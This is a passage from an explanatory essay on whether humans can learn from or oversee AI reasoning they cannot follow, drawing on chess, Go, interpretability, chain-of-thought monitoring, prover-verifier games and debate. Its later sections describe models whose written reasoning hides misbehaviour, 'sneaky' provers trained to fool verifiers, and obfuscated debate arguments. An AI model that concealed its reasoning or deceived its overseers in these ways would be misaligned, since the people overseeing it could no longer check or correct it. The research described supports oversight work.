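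*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) includes Roycroft's account of the test. From October 1984 he studied the endgame with any help he liked except the database, from which he had only twelve sample lines of play. He then played against the database, had unlimited access to it, and played against it again. For any position, he could look up only the best moves and the number of moves remaining. Michie and Hayes-Michie conclude that he couldn't master the whole endgame but achieved "at least partial mastery".

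Roycroft's description of one of the longest wins suggests that the fourth of its five stages was the hardest. White first frees a trapped piece, then drives Black back into a known defensive formation near a corner. In the third stage, White reaches one of only four positions that force Black's king out of the formation for good. The fourth stage takes more than twenty moves that appear in no textbook, and Roycroft could say little about it except that it was fluid and difficult, with moments of "excruciating slowness and mystery". The last stage, of about a dozen moves, wins the knight. Roycroft's ideas covered most of the win but left a large gap in the fourth stage.

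He and the Michies next tried the endgame of a queen against two bishops, which they expected to be even harder. Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters and analysts a perfectly played win of 71 moves, the longest possible, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others were awed by the complexity, though some may have been busy.

The three replies disagree about the basic structure of the win. One master saw no distinct phases. Another divided the win at moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third divided it at moves 10 and 43. If the phases were real, the three experts would probably have agreed more closely on where they began. The master who gave the most detailed reply wondered whether people invent phases when they translate a computer's play for human readers, and he planned to teach the endgame with patterns "real or imaginary".

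He also wrote that every manoeuvre he had noticed was already known, but he couldn't find any pattern that would tell a player which one to use next, and he suspected that none existed. The difficulty he described comes from the length of the win and the lack of reasons for choosing one manoeuvre over another. He didn't suggest that any of White's individual moves required a person to weigh too many things at once. He added that players don't need the shortest win, only an organised way to make progress, and that knowing the endgame can be won would encourage them to try.

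Longer wins are even harder to learn from. According to ChessBase, the longest known forced win takes 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven. With eight pieces and no pawns, the longest that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found takes 584. As far as anyone can tell, a grandmaster who plays through one of these wins learns almost nothing that would help with the next.

There may be nothing in these lines to learn. A move in the middle of a 500-move win may be best only because of how billions of later positions turn out, with no shorter reason for any mind, human or artificial, to find. If so, the database is a poor example of reasoning beyond human understanding, because the computer that built it only calculated outcomes and didn't understand the move either.

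### Michie's attempt to extract the rules

If people can't find the rules in a database, a program might find them and teach them to people. Michie, who had argued that software should stay within the human window, planned to bring the databases into it this way. Van Emden and Vellino describe one way to start, in which machine learning finds features shared by all the positions where a certain move is best. A rule based on those features can then replace thousands of entries.

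Choosing good features was the hard part, and people had always done it themselves. Then Stephen Muggleton, a colleague of the Michies, wrote a program called Cigol that could invent its own features. The team tried it on a very simple problem, working out from examples when a chess position with two kings and a rook is illegal. A position is illegal if, for example, the kings stand on neighbouring squares.

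In a session that Michie and Hayes-Michie reproduce, the user gave Cigol two illegal positions, one with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5, and then one with the kings on c5 and d6. Cigol prompted the user to say whether every position with the white king on the c-file, the black king on the d-file and the rook in the same corner was illegal, and the user answered no. Cigol then proposed that such positions are illegal when a new relation holds between the kings' rows, as it did between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6 in the examples. The program labelled this relation "p39" and prompted the user for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent".

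This was a clever way to keep a machine's ideas understandable, since a person either named each new concept or rejected it. But a person might reject a useful concept only because it is unfamiliar, whereas "adjacent" is easy to name because everybody already has the concept. The project also ended far from its goal of teaching experts to master endgames that were "previously impenetrable". By the end of 1988, Michie and Hayes-Michie were still testing the program on which positions are legal.

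### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. No table could list the best move for every chess position, so AlphaZero has to judge most positions using patterns that have worked in others. Its play should therefore contain more for people to learn than a database of best moves does.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero. The researchers compared lines of play that the program preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. Each position in a line produces a long list of numbers inside the network. The researchers searched for sets of weights for these numbers, with as many weights as possible set to zero, that gave the preferred lines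 a higher weighted total than the rejected ones. They treated each set as a candidate concept.

They then kept only the concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could. To test whether it was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the concept and trained it on positions that illustrated it. The concept passed if this student then chose the stronger program's moves in new positions more often than a student trained on random positions did. The great majority of the candidates failed these tests.

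In the last stage, four grandmasters each tried to solve puzzles based on a few of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero encodes knowledge that chess players don't yet have but can learn.

The result is encouraging, but four people with a few dozen puzzles each are not much evidence, and a larger study could easily find something different. Even if the lessons had taught them nothing and each person was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. No comparison group did the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles at the end.

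The grandmasters also learned from examples, because AlphaZero gave sequences of moves without explaining the idea behind them. A grandmaster who later finds the right move may have learned to recognise a kind of position, as people recognise a face, without being able to say what makes the move good. This hardly matters for a player, but an overseer who relied on the same kind of recognition could agree or disagree with a system's answer without being able to point to the step where it went wrong.

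Some evidence suggests that strong chess networks use concepts unlike ours. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in its deeper layers, which do more to determine its moves. The deeper layers might still contain the human concepts in a form the researchers couldn't detect. If they don't, a player trying to learn the network's method would first have to learn concepts that nobody has named.

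### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had much more time to learn from machines, and researchers can study far more of them. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Some of its moves broke rules that teachers had passed on for generations. Within a few years, professionals could run programs at least as strong as AlphaGo on their own computers.

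In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move would have given a player a 52 per cent chance and her own gave her 49, she lost three percentage points. On this measure, the quality of professional play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and the quality of these new moves improved.

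Players might have scored higher only because they had memorised the openings the programs play most often. A program scores the moves, so a player who copies a similar program will do well whether or not she knows why the moves are good. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied professional games from 2015 to 2019 and found that players improved most in the first part of the game, where memorising is easiest.

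But copying doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. The essayist Henrik Karlsson reports that, by Shin and colleagues' calculations, only about 40 per cent of it came from moves that players could have memorised from a program. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than those players used to make. Players couldn't have memorised these, so they must have learned something more general. Karlsson also points out that the improvement began well after the match with Lee, around the time players got free programs that showed their estimates and predicted continuations. If he is right, professionals learned much less from watching a strong machine play than from being able to consult one.

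One method that a machine found in Go was very easy for people to learn. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The weakness it found is that KataGo often fails to detect danger to a group of its own stones that forms a closed ring. An opponent can slowly surround the ring, while making moves elsewhere as a distraction, and then capture it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, studied the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games with it, without a computer's help. Nobody had found the weakness through ordinary play against KataGo, but anyone who knew the game could understand it from a short description.

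### A network that adds with waves

Researchers have gone furthest in understanding a method for addition that a small neural network found. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, as a clock starts again at 12. So 100 + 30 is 17, because 130 is 113 + 17. Researchers trained the network on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and gave it the answers but no method. At first it memorised those sums. After much more training, it suddenly began to get the other sums right as well.

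In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a network trained on addition modulo 113 had learned. The network places each number on several dials. On dial *k*, the number *n* sits *kn*/113 of a turn from the top, ignoring whole turns. On dial 14, for example, 100 sits at 0.389 of a turn and 30 at 0.717. These add up to 1.106 turns, or 0.106 without the whole turn, which is the position of 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113.

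One dial isn't enough, because 25 sits at 0.097 on the same dial, which is almost the same place. The network therefore combines several dials. It gives each possible answer *c* a score that is roughly

score(*c*) = the sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

A cosine is 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and less than 1 otherwise. If *c* is the right answer, every wave is at its peak. Wrong answers may be near the peak of one or two waves but are well below the peak of others. The network in the study used five dials, numbered 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows their scores for four possible answers to 100 + 30.

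| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores more than 33 does (1 ties with it), so 17 wins easily.

Nanda and his colleagues found the dials by breaking the network's internal representation of the numbers into waves, as an engineer might break a sound into its component notes. Only a handful of frequencies stood out. They then found that the network combines *a* and *b* with an identity that many people meet at school:

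cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Finally, they tested the explanation by removing parts of the calculation. The network failed when they removed the few important frequencies, but still worked well when they removed the rest.

Nobody would choose to add this way, but anyone with a calculator can follow the method. The network does the whole sum in one forward pass, but a person can do it one dial at a time while keeping a running total, as the doctor could with a weighted sum. It also helped that mathematicians had known about waves and the identity for centuries, so the researchers only had to recognise them.

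The methods networks use for slightly different problems have been harder to work out. Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that a small change to the network's design can lead it to a different method, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a dial. Other researchers studied networks that combine rearrangements of a few objects, such as swapping the first two and then moving the last to the front. One team explained these networks using an advanced branch of algebra, another explained very similar networks differently, and a third then concluded that both explanations were incomplete. People can think they understand a machine's method when they understand only part of it, even in a network small enough to examine number by number.

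### Addition in full-size language models

Large language models seem to use some of the same methods, along with others. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied three models with six to eight billion parameters and found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The position around the staircase shows where the number falls in cycles such as ten or a hundred, and the height shows roughly how large it is. To add two numbers, the models appear to combine their helices into the helix for the answer. The researchers could not establish exactly how the layers do this.

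In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also presented in 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that models do arithmetic with a large collection of rough rules. One small part of a network might respond whenever the answer should fall between 150 and 180, and another whenever it should be even. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them together usually pick it out. The two accounts may be compatible, since rough rules about ranges and last digits could be what someone sees when examining the helix one piece at a time.

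Researchers at Anthropic saw something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, in work they also published in 2025. One path through the network estimated that the total was near 92. Another determined that the last digit must be 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining these gives 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This is the mismatch between method and explanation that Dehaene and Naccache recalled.

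A person can follow how a language model adds, at least in outline. But addition is about the easiest thing a language model does, and people already knew the right answers and many ways to reach them. Even so, research teams spent months on it and still disagree about details. Thousands of rough rules for judging a patient's record would be much harder to learn. A doctor might understand each rule and still have no short description of what they do together, as with the fourth stage of Roycroft's endgame.

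### What made some methods easier to learn

The cases differ most in how often the same idea can be reused. The rule about multiples of four works for every pile of counters, and the five dials work for every sum. Go professionals could apply what they learned in thousands of new games. In the endgame of queen against two bishops, the masters recognised each manoeuvre but found no idea that connected them. The number of things a person has to consider at once was apparently not the main obstacle in any of these cases. But none of them was a direct test of this, so it could still be the main obstacle in other cases.

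How people could use the machine also mattered. Browne and the Go professionals could practise against it and find out at once when they were wrong. Nanda and his colleagues could remove any part of their network and see what stopped working. The masters who received Roycroft's letter had only one winning line on paper, so they may have failed partly because they had so little to work with.

### Which cases people hear about

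These examples are not a fair sample of what machines can do. Researchers usually choose a problem because they hope to understand it, and they are more likely to publish when they succeed. Adding numbers that wrap round at 113 became a standard test partly because it is simple. The Anthropic researchers who traced 36 + 59 wrote that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes.

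The filter in the AlphaZero study has a similar effect. Schut and colleagues had good reason to use it, since they wanted to find out whether grandmasters could learn anything new from the program, and they had only a little of the grandmasters' time. But it means that the grandmasters saw only ideas that had already proved teachable to another network. Their improvement shows that AlphaZero has some ideas people can learn. It says nothing about what share of its ideas they could learn, and the many candidates that failed may include some that matter a great deal to its strength. (Others were probably just noise.)

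Choosing extreme examples can also make machines look harder to understand than they are. The 71-move win was the longest in its endgame, and the records of 549 and 584 moves are famous for their length. Most wins in the same endgames are shorter, and some are probably easy to explain.

A fairer test would use a random sample of cases, such as a hundred decisions that an AI system got right and experts got wrong. Other experts could study these for a fixed time, with whatever tools they liked, and then try to solve similar new cases. The researchers would have to report the failures as well as the successes. Nobody seems to have published such a study of a modern AI system, so nobody knows whether people could learn most of what such a system has found or only a small part.

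People also choose which machine results are worth the effort of understanding. Anthropic staff, working with Claude, shortened the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days, but few people would spend even an afternoon working out why a system advised against a drug for one patient.

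## Overseeing AI reasoning that has no formal proof

The doctor can't hand the system's advice to a proof assistant, because "this patient should not start the drug" isn't an exact statement. Somebody would first have to define how much benefit is worth how much risk. Even then, the answer would depend on facts about the patient that don't follow from any axioms. Most of an overseer's decisions are like this, including whether to adopt a plan, accept a diagnosis or believe the conclusion of a research paper.

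Sometimes an overseer can test the outcome instead. The table sorts decisions by when this is possible.

| When a test is possible | Example | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| At once, and cheaply | A program that sorts addresses | Whether it works on a sample of addresses |
| Late | A plan for meeting electricity demand in ten years' time | Whether the plan was good, after the country has built the power stations |
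| Never | A claim that a new law prevented a financial crisis | Nothing, because nobody can see what would have happened without the law |

The doctor will see how her patient does, but not how the same patient would have done on the other choice. She could learn more from many patients. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, observe that a laboratory tests a new analyser against reference standards and then uses it without rechecking every result. A hospital could likewise test the system on thousands of past cases. This would check reasoning steps that involve too much for a person to hold in mind at once, without breaking them into smaller ones. But Lotz and Wenzel add that the method requires a fixed task and representative test cases, whereas an AI agent doing research gets a different task every time. A good average is also little help with an unusual patient, because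 the doctor needs a reason to trust the answer for that patient.

### What a model's written reasoning can show

She could start by reading the reasoning the system writes out. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass through its layers, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, so on hard problems some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this as a unique opportunity to watch for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last.

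Written reasoning helps with a wide step if the model has replaced it with narrow ones. For example, the doctor might read that the patient's sodium would be harmless at this dose if he hadn't lost six kilos since March. But if the model weighed all thirty entries in a single forward pass, the text would contain only the result, perhaps "on balance, no". She would know where the wide step was, but neither the text nor the Jacobian lens could show her why it was valid.

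Reading also assumes that a reader can tell which parts of the text mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems. They cut a model's written reasoning off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes to that share:

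importance = (share reaching the answer with the step) − (share reaching it without the step).

Two remarks in a model's reasoning can look equally important on the page but have very different effects on its answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem. This remark did not change its chance of reaching its answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

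Du and colleagues then had other AI models try to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Special training helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a correct one. The readers were AI models, so people might do better or worse, but the result suggests that an overseer could understand every line and not know which lines the answer depended on.

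The study also found that a small model was on course for the right answer from the first step in 61 per cent of responses with its reasoning mode on, up from 24 per cent with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who is good at long multiplication is already likely to get the right answer when she picks up her pen, but she still needs the paper to work it out. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, which would make the text a better guide to their reasoning as models grow.

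### Whether written reasoning is becoming harder to read

Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding right answers, not clear writing. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models and used another AI model to grade how readable their reasoning was. Apart from Claude, the models often produced partly illegible reasoning, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When he made a model rely on only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the illegible parts apparently helped. But when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right.

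*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports much more reassuring results. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's Gemini models, scored above 99 per cent for readability on difficult tasks. AI models did the grading in this study too, so the disagreement may come from the graders' standards, the questions or how each team ran the models.

The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Bronson Schoen reads the written reasoning of leading models for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that he found a few words, such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade", became far more frequent as training went on. He estimates that the models use them in roughly their English sense about a third of the time, and that otherwise the meaning is too vague to determine. One model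 wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then continued working on it. A contributor to the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* adds that OpenAI, in its documentation, rates GPT-5.3-Codex worse than earlier models for mixing languages.

Written reasoning can also be readable but leave out what the overseer needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that when Astra misbehaves, its written reasoning shows less evidence of it than earlier models' reasoning did. Hashim describes a press report that OpenAI built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. If the report is right, a leading model may already do more of its reasoning in vectors, which only experimental models did until recently.

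*Ring-Zero* (2026), by contrast, describes a model with a trillion parameters that learned to reason through trial and error alone. It began to label its work "Step 1" and "Step 2" without being told to. An AI judge rated its working on 90 competition problems as better organised than that of four other strong models. The developer was testing its own model, but the result is a reason to doubt that heavy training must make reasoning unreadable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that readability is currently mostly a by-product of how companies train models, because hardly anyone aims for it.

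Even clearly written reasoning can be too long for a person to check. Lotz and Wenzel write that the records of complex AI agents are "usually too long for human review". Even the small model that Du and colleagues studied wrote hundreds of steps for a competition problem, and sometimes more than a thousand. At ten seconds a step, a thousand steps take nearly three hours to read. An overseer could have another AI read the record and report anything suspicious, but she would then have to trust that AI. Lotz and Wenzel prefer a design from cancer medicine in which the system ties each intermediate finding to a named source, such as a scan or a database entry. A doctor can then check how the findings fit together without reconstructing the whole line of thought. If thirty findings interacted, however, she would still have to hold too many in mind at once.

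### Training models to write for a weaker reader

Developers could also reward clarity directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a strong model only to get right answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions produced after less training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

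The researchers then set up a game between the strong model, called the prover, and a verifier whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing. In each round they trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned a reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. The verifier learned from the sneaky solutions in later rounds and became harder to fool. Nobody taught the prover what people find clear, but people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, they did as well as they had with the model's original solutions, and the model solved far more problems than it originally had.

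A model trained to be readable as well as correct solved fewer problems than one trained only for right answers. OpenAI says the readable model achieved half the improvement. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that it solved 60 per cent of problems, while the other model solved 80 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

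The tax isn't necessarily a sign of wide steps, though a model that had to write for a weaker reader would lose any good answers that depended on weighing many things at once. Grade-school problems don't need wide steps, and Kim and Lee largely removed the tax by dividing the work between two models. One model, the solver, learned only to get right answers. The other, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker model could check them. The solutions were right on 57.0 per cent of test problems before translation and 56.9 per cent after. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 per cent right. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

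The translator has to keep the solver's answer but can change the reasoning. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a mathematical answer is right, because a valid argument stays valid whatever else is true. In medicine, however, the doctor might read a clear and accurate case against the drug based on four entries, while a fifth entry that the translator left out reverses the conclusion. Training for readability narrows a wide step only if the narrow version includes everything that matters, and a weak verifier may not detect an omission.

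Another approach has a weak model take part in the reasoning. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a strong "senior" model trains alongside a "junior" model that doesn't change. The junior can take over at the end of any word, so the senior does better if it writes text that the junior can continue. This kept the senior's choice of words closer to the junior's and made its text more predictable to the junior. A person might still be unable to follow text that the junior can predict, but the method shapes the reasoning itself, not just an explanation that another model writes afterwards.

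Companies may need to make a deliberate effort to keep their models' writing readable, even in text meant for users. Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, reports on work by the cognitive scientists Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald. They found that AI prose has become denser and relies more than human prose on grammatical constructions known to slow readers down. They blame training that rewards correctness and brevity over successful communication.

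### How debate reduces a long argument to one small claim

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. One debater supports its answer with a few smaller claims, and the other picks one to dispute. They then argue about that claim in the same way, until they reach something the judge can settle easily.

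*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI has written a large change to a program, and a second AI, the critic, objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, which uses a function from a shared library, so the first AI quotes the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one the company uses, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

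If every claim rests on two smaller ones and the argument is twenty levels deep, it has about a million claims at the bottom. The judge follows one path down and checks only one of them. This method depends on the honest debater knowing which claims to dispute.

In the doctor's case, one AI might claim that the patient's low sodium is harmless, and the other might reply that it is harmless only in patients who aren't losing weight. The doctor would then check the patient's weight. Debate narrows the step for her because the AIs break the question into smaller claims. She never considers all thirty entries, so she relies on the opposing AI to mention any that would change the answer. At each level, someone has to judge whether the smaller claims support the larger one. That judgement is itself a wide step if the larger claim rests on eight others that all interact.

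### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could often produce a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater knew was there but couldn't find. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated.

For example, fast tests like Gary Miller's can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose one debater claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it isn't, and supports this by dividing its possible factors into a thousand ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and learn that at least one of the thousand claims is false. To find out which, they would have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do this for such a number in a reasonable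 time.

Checking claims at random doesn't help much. If an argument has *n* claims and *f* of them are false, the chance that *m* random checks find a false one is

1 − (1 − *f*/*n*)ᵐ.

If one of an argument's 10,000 claims is false, checking a hundred of them will find it about 1 per cent of the time. If the conclusion would fail only if at least a tenth of the claims were false, a hundred checks would almost certainly expose a failing argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can justify trust in an argument only when the argument is small enough to search or can survive many errors. They think many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

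The judge can't reject every long argument that a single mistake would invalidate, because honest arguments can also be like that. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater says it probably has no serious mistake, the other says it probably does, and nearly every claim the judge checks turns out to be true.

This matters for wide steps because an AI may reach an answer quickly by using concepts that people lack. An argument that avoids those concepts could be enormously longer, and the concepts might not help the AI find an error in it. Similarly, a doctor who recognises an illness at sight might struggle to find the mistake in a thousand-line argument that the patient is well.

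### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward for correctly pointing out errors in the estimates, and larger errors earn larger rewards.

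Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and still reject the argument, because it is sure that one claim is false. The prover can pick a claim and prove it true, but this only shows that the estimate was ten points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error it can expose shrinks to about one point. A flaw that neither AI can locate therefore no longer helps the prover much.

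The proof that this works relies on several assumptions. If the prover is honest, it must know the answer to every smaller question that might come up. The person at the end must judge correctly. And the argument must be stable, which means that small errors in the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

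probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, ρ is 4, because critics would have to discredit a quarter of those studies to change the majority. If an argument has ten claims that all have to be true, ρ is 10. For the lamp with thirty switches, ρ is 30, because a mistake about any one switch gives the wrong answer. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly like ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Five rounds would take about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4, but 100,000 when it is 10.

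The estimator can defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct, so the method errs towards caution and misses some correct conclusions. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new method for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

The method also needs a lot of computation when many claims interact. The estimator has to consider every combination of true and false among the smaller claims, because the truth of one may depend on the others. With *q* claims, the bound on its work contains the factor *q* × 2³*ᵠ*, which is 128 for two claims, about 16,000 for four, more than 10 billion for ten and a 29-digit number for thirty. A better method might need less work, but with this one the prover must first replace a step that relates thirty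 claims with steps that relate only a few each.

The guarantee is that, under the right conditions, training AIs to win these debates will usually teach them to answer correctly. The judge still can't always tell who is right in a particular debate, so an overseer who relied on the method would be trusting the training more than anything she saw for herself. The theory is also still being revised, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

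### How well judges do in practice

Most experiments on debate have used much simpler rules and short texts. In a common design, two AI debaters have read a story and quote from it to a judge who hasn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered hard questions more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, which might argue for either answer. Stronger AI judges reached 75.6 per cent accuracy, while a judge who had read the text reached 92.5 per cent.

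Much of the benefit of debate seems to come from seeing the best evidence for each side, and rebuttal may matter less. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training single advisers the same way had no apparent effect. But a judge who read separate speeches for both answers was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a judge with one adviser.

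*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can change people's minds when they start out wrong. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The table shows how often participants chose the true claim from a pair.

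| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser arguing for one claim | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Debate helped, but people who read one were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, when random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. They had also started ten points below the people with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. People who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate chose correctly three quarters of the time, but only about a quarter were that confident.

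Debate helped AI judges less than human judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in groups of three, an outnumbered copy gave in more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern. So a developer who replaces human judges with a weaker AI to save money can't assume that debate will work as well, and using several copies of the same AI may not help.

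Carro and colleagues also review earlier work, in which debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. An AI that could weigh thirty factors would have a different advantage, because the doctor and the AI would both have the whole record and the AI would be better only at relating its parts. None of these experiments tested that kind of advantage. Researchers could test it by giving judges Halford's five-way cake problems and seeing whether debate raises their accuracy above chance.

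### Refusing conclusions that nobody can explain

An overseer could also avoid wide steps altogether by not acting on any conclusion she can't follow. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, proposes a similar rule for mathematics students who use AI: "let verification set the ceiling". What students may safely delegate then depends on how much of the AI's work they can check themselves.

The drawback is that many true conclusions have no explanation that an outsider could follow. Barnes and Christiano think human experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Part of an expert's confidence comes from concepts and experience that she can't break down into simpler steps. An overseer who ignored everything an AI couldn't explain would miss some true conclusions, just as a hospital that ignored every nurse who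 said a patient "looked wrong" would miss some emergencies.

If the doctor disregards the system's "no", she still has to decide whether to prescribe the drug, using only the three factors she can weigh. Suppose the system is right about 95 patients in 100 and the doctor alone is right about 85. If she always follows her own judgement, she makes ten more mistakes per hundred patients than if she always followed the system. If the system can explain 60 of its answers in a way she understands, and she accepts only those, she makes about four more, assuming that the answers it can't explain are just as accurate as the rest.

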